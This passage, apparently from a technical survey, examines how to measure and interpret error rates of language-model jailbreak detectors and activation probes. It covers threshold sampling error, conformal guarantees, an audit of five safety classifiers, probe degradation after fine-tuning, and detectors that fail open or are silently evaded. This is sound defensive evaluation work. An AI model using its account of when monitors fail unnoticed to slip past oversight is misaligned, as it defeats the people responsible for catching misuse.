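| 5,000 | 1% | 50th-highest | 0.74% to 1.29% |
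| 10,000 | 1% | 100th-highest | 0.81% to 1.20% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50th-highest | 0.37% to 0.65% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10th-highest | 0.05% to 0.17% |

At low FPRs, the relative error in the FPR is about 1/√r, where r is the number of benign scores that reach the threshold. When r is 10, the standard deviation is about 32% of the target FPR. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 such scores, which requires 10,000 benign conversations for a target of 1% and 100,000 for a target of 0.1%.

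An FPR measured on new inputs contains both kinds of error. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that the number of false alarms then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution whose rate is random. If the operator tests the threshold on another 1,000 benign conversations, the number of false alarms will usually be between 3 and 20. A measured FPR of 0.3% or 2.0% is therefore compatible with a correctly set threshold. The two errors contribute about equally to this spread.

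Shire and Kim set some of their 1% thresholds on 1,000 benign prompts and others on 5,000. They split their benign prompts at random 1,000 times, set a new threshold each time and averaged the results. This keeps one unusual split from deciding the results, but they still depend on which prompts were in the collection.

Ties need a separate rule. If 12 of 1,000 benign inputs share the highest possible score, any threshold that flags one of them flags all 12, or 1.2% of the sample. Shire and Kim's rule chooses the lowest score that flags at most 1%. No score qualifies here, so the detector would flag nothing.

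### How the error affects detection

A threshold's sampling error also changes the TPR, especially where the ROC curve is steep. In the normal model with an AUC of 0.95, the TPR is 50% at an FPR of 1%. If the threshold comes from 1,000 benign scores, the true FPR could be from 0.48% to 1.70%, and the TPR from 40% to 58%.

The effect can be much larger for attacks whose scores are close together. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's 5% threshold on about 1,000 prompts from real users, so the true FPR could be roughly 3.7% to 6.4%. MTK's TPR for SAA prompts on Llama-2 jumps from 11.4% to 100% with a small rise in the FPR. The Wilson interval for the 11.4% (57 of 500 prompts) is 8.9% to 14.5%, but it treats the threshold as fixed, and another sample of benign prompts could have given a far higher TPR. Tehabsim and colleagues contrast this with the same attacks on Llama-3, where MTK's misses were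 stable.

A bootstrap can include both sources of error. On each repetition, the evaluator resamples the benign inputs, sets a new threshold from them, and calculates the TPR on a resampled set of attacks.

### Testing on the inputs that set the threshold

An interval around an FPR measured on the inputs that set the threshold would be meaningless, because the evaluator chose the count.

The measured FPR can also be too low on average. If the operator sets the threshold just above the highest of 100 benign scores, the measured FPR is 0%. But a new benign input is as likely as any of the 100 to have the highest score, so the expected FPR is 1/101, or about 1%. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) accounts for this in a detector of hidden signals in generated text. The detector's threshold was the highest of 512 scores from cases without a signal, and the paper gives the chance of a false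 alarm as at most 1/513, about 0.2%. It describes this as "not a universal false-positive rate", because the calculation covers only the registered test setting.

Choosing among many detectors also calls for separate data. *SALLIE* (2026), which introduces a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, searched many configurations for those with an FPR of at most 0.1% on validation data. For text, 53 configurations met this limit on both development models, and the paper chose the one with the lowest average FNR. It reports error rates from a separate test set.

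*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) also keeps the two sets of data separate, so exact intervals remain valid. It tests many thresholds at once and widens each interval to compensate.

### Limits that hold for a particular threshold

An operator may want to be confident that the true FPR is below the limit. The usual method, choosing the lowest threshold whose measured FPR is within the limit, does not provide this confidence. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 examples each, with a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true FPR below the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the measured FPR over several parts of the data, did no better.

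Their solution uses the order-statistic calculation to choose a more cautious threshold. The operator picks an acceptable chance of exceeding the limit, such as 5%, and finds the lowest threshold that keeps the chance at or below that level. For 1,000 benign scores and a 1% limit, this threshold is just above the fifth-highest score. The detector flags four of the 1,000 conversations, and the chance that its true FPR exceeds 1% is about 3%.

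Gaining this confidence means missing more attacks. The average FPR falls to about 0.5%, which lowers the TPR from 50% to 40% in the normal model with an AUC of 0.95.

The sample must also be large enough that a threshold just above the highest benign score carries an acceptable risk, because any lower threshold is riskier (*Neyman-Pearson classification*, 2018). The minimum size comes from the same calculation as the rule of three. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of exceeding the false positive limit needs at least 299 benign scores for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

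### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn a detector's score into a decision with a guaranteed average error rate. They compare a new input with n stored benign inputs and calculate:

p-value = (1 + number of stored scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the new input if the p-value is no higher than the limit. With 1,000 stored scores and a limit of 1%, it flags the input when at most nine stored scores equal or exceed the new one. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest stored score, and its true FPR again follows Beta(10, 991).

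The guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm on a new benign input to 1%, averaged over all the samples the operator might have stored. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that this controls only the mean of the FPR's Beta distribution across samples, while the tail gives the chance of drawing a sample with a high FPR. An operator who stores one sample and uses it for months could have an FPR of 1.5% for that whole time without contradicting the guarantee.

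*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests storing about 1,000 examples. With that many, a 10% limit typically gives a true error rate between 8% and 12%. For a limit of α and n examples, the standard deviation of the true rate is about √(α(1 − α) / (n + 2)), by a result in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The same relative precision at a 1% limit would require about 11,000 examples.

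Small samples also make the method stricter than the limit requires, because it can only use whole ranks. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives a formula for the gap between the limit and the average FPR. With 150 benign scores and a limit of 1%, the average FPR is 1/151, or 0.66%. With fewer than 99 benign scores, the lowest possible p-value is above 1%, so the detector cannot flag anything.

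All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the stored inputs and the new one wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the stored inputs are curated prompts and the new one comes from a real user, or if the underlying model changed after the stored inputs were scored. The guarantees apply to benign traffic as a whole, not to each group of users, and they don't set a minimum detection rate.

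### An audit of five production classifiers

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) applied a related method to five classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The audit started from 150 benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones, taken from the XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard datasets.

Punjabi treats detection as a permutation test, which compares a result with those from equally likely rearrangements of the data. It compares a prompt's score with the scores of its paraphrases. If a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, the prompt's score is equally likely to have any rank among them. A threshold set separately for each prompt can then control the chance of a false alarm without knowing how the classifier works.

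| Measure, range across classifiers | Default thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Benign inputs flagged | 5% to 92% | 11% to 23% |
| JailbreakBench attacks flagged | 36% to 100% | 10% to 42% |

The default thresholds give very different false alarm rates on this kind of prompt. For a single classifier, 8 false alarms on 150 independent prompts would give a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 10.2%, and 138 would give 86.5% to 95.4%. But these prompts were chosen to look dangerous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. The sample is also too small to confirm a false alarm rate below 2%, which would be the upper limit even with no false alarms.

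The new thresholds reduced false alarms but also eliminated most detections. Four of the five classifiers caught 10% to 14% of attacks, which is no higher than the rate at which the classifiers flagged benign inputs. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%. Punjabi attributes the difference to whether a classifier has learned to ignore changes of wording, and found a similar pattern in Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard. Another possible reason is that the method compares each attack with its paraphrases. If the paraphrases are just as harmful, a good classifier will give them all high scores, and the original won't stand out.

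Punjabi describes the 10% to 14% as close to the method's structural floor. Any rank test has such a floor. With nine paraphrases, for example, a benign original has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first, so the method can't have a false-positive limit below 10% unless it never flags anything.

The results also raise doubts about exchangeability. If the prompts were exchangeable, the originals' ranks would be evenly distributed with any classifier, apart from ties. Punjabi found that they were far from even, with a maximum gap of 0.13 to 0.28 between the observed and expected cumulative shares. One explanation is that prompts selected for looking dangerous tend to look less dangerous after rewording. The guarantee would not hold for such prompts. Punjabi also proposes a split-conformal version that doesn't need a separate threshold for each prompt, but it too requires exchangeability.

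### Small sets of attacks

The same intervals apply to the TPR. A detector that catches 18 of 19 attacks has a measured TPR of 94.7%, with an exact interval from 74.0% to 99.9% and a Wilson interval from 75.4% to 99.1%. The Wald interval runs from 85% to 105%. If the detector caught all 19, the one-sided lower limit would still be 85%. To measure a TPR of 95% to within two percentage points, the evaluator needs about 460 independent attacks.

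One of the PAP families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested has 19 prompts. On Llama-2, MTK detected 14 of them, a TPR of 73.7% with an exact interval from 49% to 91%. Reporting that TPR to a tenth of a percentage point overstates its precision.

*SALLIE* compares two detectors on the same attacks with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the inputs on which the detectors disagree. Suppose one detector catches 18 of 19 attacks, and another catches 14 of those 18 and misses the remaining attack too. They disagree on four attacks, all in favour of the first detector. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either detector, all four would favour the same one 12.5% of the time, so the evidence that the first detector is better is weak.

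A report should give the counts behind each rate, the interval and the method used to calculate it. It should also identify the benign inputs that set the threshold, how many there were, and whether they were separate from the test. For example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the threshold | 50th-highest score of 5,000 benign conversations from live traffic |
| Target FPR | 1%, with a 95% range of 0.74% to 1.29% for the true FPR |
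| False alarms in the test | 24 of 2,000 other conversations from the same traffic: 1.2%, exact 95% interval 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Attacks caught | 18 of 19: 94.7%, exact 95% interval 74.0% to 99.9% |

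## What counts as degraded or compromised performance

Researchers have no common definition of degraded performance. They describe detectors as stale, damaged, miscalibrated or collapsed, and the same before-and-after results can meet one study's definition but not another's. Calling a detector degraded requires choosing a metric, an earlier result to compare with, and the size of change that matters.

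### Four kinds of loss

| Loss | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse ranking | Attacks score above benign inputs less often | AUC |
| Moved operating point | The detector flags a different share of attacks or benign inputs at the threshold in use | TPR and FPR at that threshold |
| Worse probability calibration | Inputs with a stated probability of 90% are attacks more or less often than 90% of the time | Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies |
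| Lost coverage | The detector misses an attack family that it used to catch | TPR for each family |

These losses can occur separately. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a score, computed from a model's internal states, that indicates whether the model is complying with a request. The study fitted the score and its threshold in one domain and applied them in another, for all 380 ordered pairs of 20 domains. The AUC was at least 0.79 in every pair and on average nearly matched the AUC within a single domain. But a threshold set for an FPR of 5% in the first domain gave a median FPR of 7% in the second, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of pairs. The expected calibration error rose from 0.023 to 0.156.

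*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found that probes for models that read both images and text also became worse at ranking hazards above benign inputs. Moving a threshold from one benchmark to another raised the FPR from 5% to as much as 79.5%. Resetting the thresholds on the second benchmark's benign inputs brought the FPR back to about 5%, but the probes then caught an average of only 6.4% to 14.4% of the hazards. Probes trained on the second benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%. Even thresholds chosen with the test labels raised the original probes' average catch rate to at most 14.8%, so no threshold could have fixed them.

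### A relative drop or an absolute floor

A relative criterion compares a detector with its own earlier result, while an absolute floor is the lowest result the operator will accept. A detector whose AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.93 is clearly worse than before but may still be good enough to use. If another detector's AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.69, it has hardly changed but is now below a floor of 0.70.

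The same drop in AUC can also reduce detection by very different amounts. In the normal model, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 reduces the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 83% to 45%. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 reduces it from 13% to 8.5%.

A relative criterion needs a fixed starting point. Suppose an operator compares each version of a detector with the previous one and investigates any drop in AUC of 0.05 or more. Five updates that each lower the AUC by 0.04 would take it from 0.95 to 0.75 without triggering an investigation. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline at the second update, when the AUC was 0.87 and still well above a floor of 0.70.

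### No longer usable, or reliably evaded

"Compromised" can mean that a detector no longer works well enough to use, for example because an update has changed the model whose internal states it reads. Repeating the original test will usually show this.

It can also mean that an adversary has found a way to evade the detector reliably. Repeating the original test won't show this, because none of its prompts use the new method. With the detector and prompts unchanged, the AUC, the TPR on old attacks and the FPR on benign traffic can all stay the same. Evidence has to come from people who are actively trying to evade the detector, or from reports of successful misuse, and it goes out of date as attacks change.

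Whether a detector is compromised in this sense depends on how often the attack method works, how many kinds of request it works on, and how much effort it takes. A single missed attack isn't enough, since every detector with a TPR below 100% misses some.

### AUC before and after a model update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, gives explicit criteria for a loss of ranking. The study tested activation probes, whose scores can change when the underlying language model changes, even if the prompts and the probe stay the same. Duan fixed three criteria before the full set of tests:

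| Criterion | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | AUC of at least 0.75 before the update | Leaves out probes that never worked well |
| Big drop | AUC falls by 0.05 or more | Identifies losses large enough to change operational conclusions |
| Operational failure | AUC below 0.70 after the update | Identifies probes that are no longer usable, wherever they started |

Duan trained the probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: recognising harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. For each task and model, Duan trained probes on six layers, using five subsamples of the training data per layer. The probes then stayed frozen while the models went through 12 updates.

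Five of the updates were kinds of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were kinds of fine-tuning, or further training, and all used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Merged LoRA makes these weights part of the main model, and QLoRA quantises the main model before training starts.

Each combination of model, task, update, layer and subsample is one test cell, which makes 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Three kinds of quantisation were available only for Qwen, which leaves 2,520 cells, all eligible.

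| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and internal states | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

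Quantisation caused big drops in 16 of 840 cells, and fine-tuning in 752 of 1,680. Duan repeated the count with limits from 0.03 to 0.07 instead of 0.05, and the share of big drops stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. The contrast therefore holds across this range, but this doesn't show that 0.05 is the right limit for an operator, and Duan doesn't derive it from the consequences of errors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses the same limit. Its standard probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after LoRA and QLoRA updates to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B model.

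The percentages are less precise than the number of cells suggests. The 720 LoRA cells come from only three sets of added weights for each of the two models, and many cells share the same test prompts. Duan's 95% interval for the LoRA rate, 39.8% to 47.0%, is probably too narrow because it treats the cells as independent. Each test set also had at most about 300 prompts, so some cells could have fallen above or below the 0.05 limit by chance.

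The results by task show how much depends on the choice of metric:

| Task | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
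| Unsafe prompts among similar safe ones | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

Probes for personal information lost the most AUC, but probes for high-stakes situations lost the most detection at an FPR of 1%. The personal-information probes started with AUCs closest to the floor of 0.70, which helps to explain why so many fell below it. The high-stakes prompts were synthetic, so Duan treats that result as a diagnostic rather than an estimate for real use. When they are left out, big drops occur in 2.5% of the quantisation cells and 48% to 59% of the fine-tuning cells, so the overall contrast changes little.

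After a big drop in AUC, the model's internal states may still contain the information a probe needs. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Another repair, which needed no new labels, translated the updated model's internal states back towards the old ones. Of the 216 cells tested, 111 needed repair, and this method succeeded in all of them.

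The definition of success was lenient. A probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose back above 0.70, so one that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. Repairs often far exceeded this standard. Personal-information probes, for example, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would lose the most performance, using only information available before testing the updated model. When the predictor had to rank cells from an unfamiliar update, task or model, its rankings correlated with the actual changes at 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages over similar cells. Duan recommends using such predictions to decide which probes to retest first, but not as a substitute for retesting.

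### Why AUC can miss a moved operating point

If benign scores in the normal model have a mean of 0, attack scores have a mean of 3.29, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is 0.99. A threshold of 2.33 then gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 83%.

Now an update raises every score by 1 while the threshold stays at 2.33. A benign input reaches the threshold if its old score was at least 1.33, so the new FPR is:

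FPR = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1) = 9.2%

The order of the scores is the same, so the AUC is still 0.99. The operator would get the same result by keeping the old scores and lowering the threshold by 1.

| Change to every score | AUC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.0% | 83% |
| Raised by 1 | 0.99 | 9.2% | 98% |
| Lowered by 1 | 0.99 | 0.04% | 49% |

When scores rise, the detector fails closed, flagging far more benign inputs than intended. With a million benign conversations a day, false alarms would increase from 10,000 to 92,000. When scores fall, it fails open, becoming far more permissive than intended. Users would probably complain about the extra false alarms but have no reason to complain when the detector fails open.

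### Doubling or halving the false positive rate

Shire and Kim therefore count a detector as damaged if an update at least doubles its FPR at the frozen threshold (it fails closed) or cuts that FPR by at least half (it fails open).

They tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 updates between publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters. They repeated the test on a second dataset for two of the updates, which made 18 main cases. They set each threshold to give an FPR of 1% on the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the new one.

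The FPR rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B's instruction-trained version replaced its base version. The AUC fell by 0.0058 in that case and changed by no more than that in any of the 18. Ten detectors failed closed and one failed open, but none of the 18 had a big drop or an operational failure by Duan's criteria.

These are some of the results:

| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of before | TPR before and after | AUC before and after |
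|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The multiples are averages over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so the first one differs slightly from 15.12 / 1.01. The detector in the last row lost half of its detections, although its AUC fell by only 0.004. All ten detectors that failed closed caught more attacks than before, because attack scores rose along with benign ones.

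The number of damaged cases depends partly on where Shire and Kim put the limits, which they chose after seeing their first scores. In four of the ten cases that failed closed, the range across random splits included a multiple below 2. With a target FPR of 5%, only six of the 18 cases counted as damaged. But a larger multiple isn't necessarily a larger problem, because doubling a 5% rate affects far more users than doubling a 1% rate.

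The study also can't show which kinds of update do the most damage. Eight of the first nine cases failed closed, compared with two of the other nine. In most of the first group, an instruction-trained model replaced a base model, and both models received plain text. In the second group, most updates were to models that already had instruction training, and the models received their normal chat formats. Either difference could explain why more of the first group failed closed.

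Duan found large drops in AUC far more often than Shire and Kim did. One difference is that Duan counted probes on all six layers, while Shire and Kim's main cases use the layer with the best AUC before the update. On other layers, the AUC of their probes fell by as much as 0.106. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model nine times with LoRA, and the median AUC loss at the chosen layer was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. They could not separate the effects of the model, data, task and amount of training, so this difference remains unexplained.

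### Checking the false positive rate without new labels

An operator who keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold can score them again after an update. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores on the old model, μ₀ and σ₀, and on the new model, μ₁ and σ₁.
2. Treat both sets of scores as normally distributed, and estimate the share of each that reaches the threshold T.
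3. Divide the new share by the old one.
4. Report damage if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

The estimated ratio is:

ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

In the example where every score rises by 1, the ratio is 9.2% / 1% = 9.2, so the check reports damage.

Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. They set thresholds and ran the check on one part of the benign prompts, then measured the actual change in FPR on another part.

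| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Big drop or operational failure in AUC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count performed about as well as the estimate and doesn't require normally distributed scores. It still made mistakes because only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts reached the threshold before the update. The general test flagged nearly half of the undamaged cases because a score distribution can change without changing the FPR much. Shire and Kim give no intervals for these percentages.

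Real updates change the spread of scores as well as their mean. Across 63 cases from the second group, the changes in mean and standard deviation together predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for the change in mean alone. Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about this model before they had any test scores for the group. The model used the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it predicted, so it can explain the effect of an update but can't forecast it.

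Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target in each of the nine headline cases from the first group. For the Mistral update with the largest increase, the TPR fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold. The threshold shift therefore explained most of the damage, but it had also hidden a small decline in ranking performance.

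Benign prompts can't show whether a detector still catches attacks. If attack scores fall while benign scores stay the same, the FPR doesn't change, and neither the estimated-rate check nor the direct count shows any damage. Detecting this loss requires labelled attacks.

### Simulated drift and misleading confidence

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that produced a very different result. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. They then added random noise to the embeddings, instead of updating the model, and tested the frozen classifier on the noisy embeddings.

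A seemingly small amount of noise reduced the AUC from 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than chance. The classifier's mean confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer, fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. An operator who monitored only average confidence could have missed the collapse. The noise often moved a score to the wrong side of the decision boundary without moving it closer to the boundary, so the classifier gave wrong answers with high confidence. At the highest noise level, the expected calibration error had risen from 1.2% to 22.6%.

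The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues say. They describe it as 2% of the embedding's length, equivalent to a rotation of about one degree. But their formula for random noise adds a separate error, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to each of 896 numbers. The combined length of these errors is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. The embedding has a length of 1, so the noise is about 60% of its length and rotates it by about 31 degrees.

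Random noise also differs from a real update because the simulation changes each text's embedding independently, which destroys information. An update applies the same new weights to every text, so the embeddings change in related ways, and a new probe can often learn to classify the new embeddings. This is why Duan's retrained probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUC.

In another version of the simulation, Sahoo and colleagues added the same small vector to every embedding and reported a similar collapse. This should, by their formulas, move all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave the AUC almost unchanged. They don't explain why it didn't. They warn that real updates may cause different kinds of drift and list the size of that drift as an open question. The study is therefore better evidence that confidence can stay high when a detector fails than that ordinary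 updates cause such failures.

### A limit on estimated risk

An operator can set a limit on the harm that might get past the safeguards, instead of on AUC or FPR. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), written with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

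The developer first pays a team of testers to get harmful answers past the safeguards and records how long each success takes. It adds time for obstacles that it tests separately, such as having to replace a banned account. It then combines these times with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt serious misuse and how long they would persist:

annual risk = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and p(t) is the probability of success after spending time t. The average is over the amounts of time that people would spend. If someone would need 30 days with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, they would need 90 days to reach the same chance. Fewer people would persist that long, so the risk is lower.

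Under this approach, the safeguards are inadequate if the assistant adds more risk than a stated limit. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, and testers keep looking for weaknesses after release. If they find one that would push the risk over the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month period with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because serious misuse takes time even with an unprotected assistant. A month would be too long for harms someone could cause within days. Clymer and colleagues describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

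AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the aim as finding which thresholds on safeguard metrics correspond to a given level of risk. In principle, an operator could derive the lowest acceptable TPR from a risk limit. But this approach sets no limit on false alarms. A detector that flagged every user would greatly reduce misuse, so the operator needs a separate limit on the FPR.

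OpenAI's published standards also concern risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with high capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, such harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

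OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes judging at each stage of development whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Under such a standard, a detector could lose much of its AUC without the safeguards becoming inadequate, if other protections made up for the loss.

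### Three invented results

Suppose that a detector starts with an AUC of 0.99, an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 83%, and that one of three things happens:

- An update raises every score by one standard deviation.
- An update moves attack scores closer to benign scores, which stay the same.
- An adversary finds a method that always evades the detector, with no update.

Testing the risk-based definition also requires an estimate of how long the detector delays an attacker. Suppose that the attacker needs 20 harmful answers, that every attempt has the same chance of getting through, and that each flag results in a ban, after which replacing the account takes a day. The expected delay is 20 × TPR / (1 − TPR) days, or 99 days at the detector's initial TPR. Suppose also that, under the operator's risk model, misuse exceeds the acceptable limit if the delay is less than 30 days.

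| Measure | Before | Raised scores | Closer scores | New evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on the original test | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| FPR | 1% | 9.2% | 1% | 1% |
| TPR on the original test | 83% | 98% | 41% | 83% |
| TPR against the attacker's method | 83% | 98% | 41% | 0% |
| Expected delay | 99 days | 787 days | 14 days | None |

The definitions disagree about all three:

| Definition of inadequate or degraded performance | Raised scores | Closer scores | New evasion |
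|---|---|---|---|
| AUC falls by 0.05 or more | No | Yes | No |
| AUC is below 0.70 | No | No | No |
| FPR at the frozen threshold doubles or halves | Yes | No | No |
| Estimated misuse risk passes the limit | No | Yes | Yes |

Raising every detector score makes misuse harder but multiplies false alarms by nine, so it counts as damage only under the FPR definition. Moving attack scores closer to benign ones halves the TPR without changing the FPR. That leaves the AUC far above the floor of 0.70, but the detector delays the attacker by only two weeks.

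The new evasion affects only the risk estimate, and only if the testers have found the method. Adding the new attacks to the original test might not lower the AUC enough to meet the AUC definition. If they made up a tenth of the test's attacks and scored no differently from benign inputs, the pooled AUC would be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.941. That fall of 0.049 is just too small to count as a big drop.

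## Measuring performance over time

A detector with fixed weights and no randomness always gives the same text the same score. If its measured performance changes, the cause must be new attacks, new benign traffic, new labels or, for an activation probe, a new version of the underlying language model.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing last year's result on last year's data with this year's result on this year's data mixes these causes together. An evaluator can separate them by changing one and holding the rest fixed:

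| What changes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Whether the detector catches newer attacks |
| Benign inputs | Whether newer traffic causes more false alarms |
| Labels | How much of the change comes from reviewers' judgements |
| Underlying model | How an update affects a probe |

Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the benign prompts, from curated instructions to real users' prompts, and Shire and Kim changed only the underlying model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also scored the same prompts before and after each update. Its fine-tuning data came from a different dataset, so the updated model had not been trained on the test prompts.

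The AUC alone can't show which class of inputs has changed. Suppose that a detector follows the normal model, with an AUC of 0.95 and a threshold set for an FPR of 1%. Over a year, the average attack score falls by half a standard deviation and the average benign score rises by the same amount. Testing all four combinations of old and new data gives:

| Test data | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
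| Old attacks, old benign inputs | 0.95 | 50% | 1.0% |
| New attacks, old benign inputs | 0.90 | 31% | 1.0% |
| Old attacks, new benign inputs | 0.90 | 50% | 3.4% |
| New attacks, new benign inputs | 0.83 | 31% | 3.4% |

Either change alone lowers the AUC to 0.90, but at a frozen threshold the TPR depends only on the attacks and the FPR only on the benign inputs. Reporting both rates therefore shows whether the attacks or the benign inputs changed.

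### Training on the past and testing on the future

A random split of dated data can put December's attacks in the training set and January's attacks from the same year in the test set. The detector then learns from attacks that nobody had seen in January. Attacks in the same family resemble each other, so even one leaked example can help the detector recognise the others. A chronological split avoids this by training only on data from before the test period.

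Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference for malicious Android apps. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid:

| How they divided the data | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
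| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on earlier apps, testing on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

TESSERACT, a 2019 paper on malware classification, recommends that all training data be older than all test data, that the malicious and benign examples in each test period come from the same dates, and that the share of malicious examples match real use. Without matching dates, a classifier can learn to recognise the period instead of the harm. For example, a harm detector tested on attacks from 2023 and benign conversations from 2026 might tell them apart by which AI models they mention.

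Random splits are still useful, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that they serve a different purpose from chronological splits. A random split estimates performance on more data of the same kind, while a chronological split estimates performance on future data. Data from a single moment can't show change over time, no matter how the evaluator splits it.

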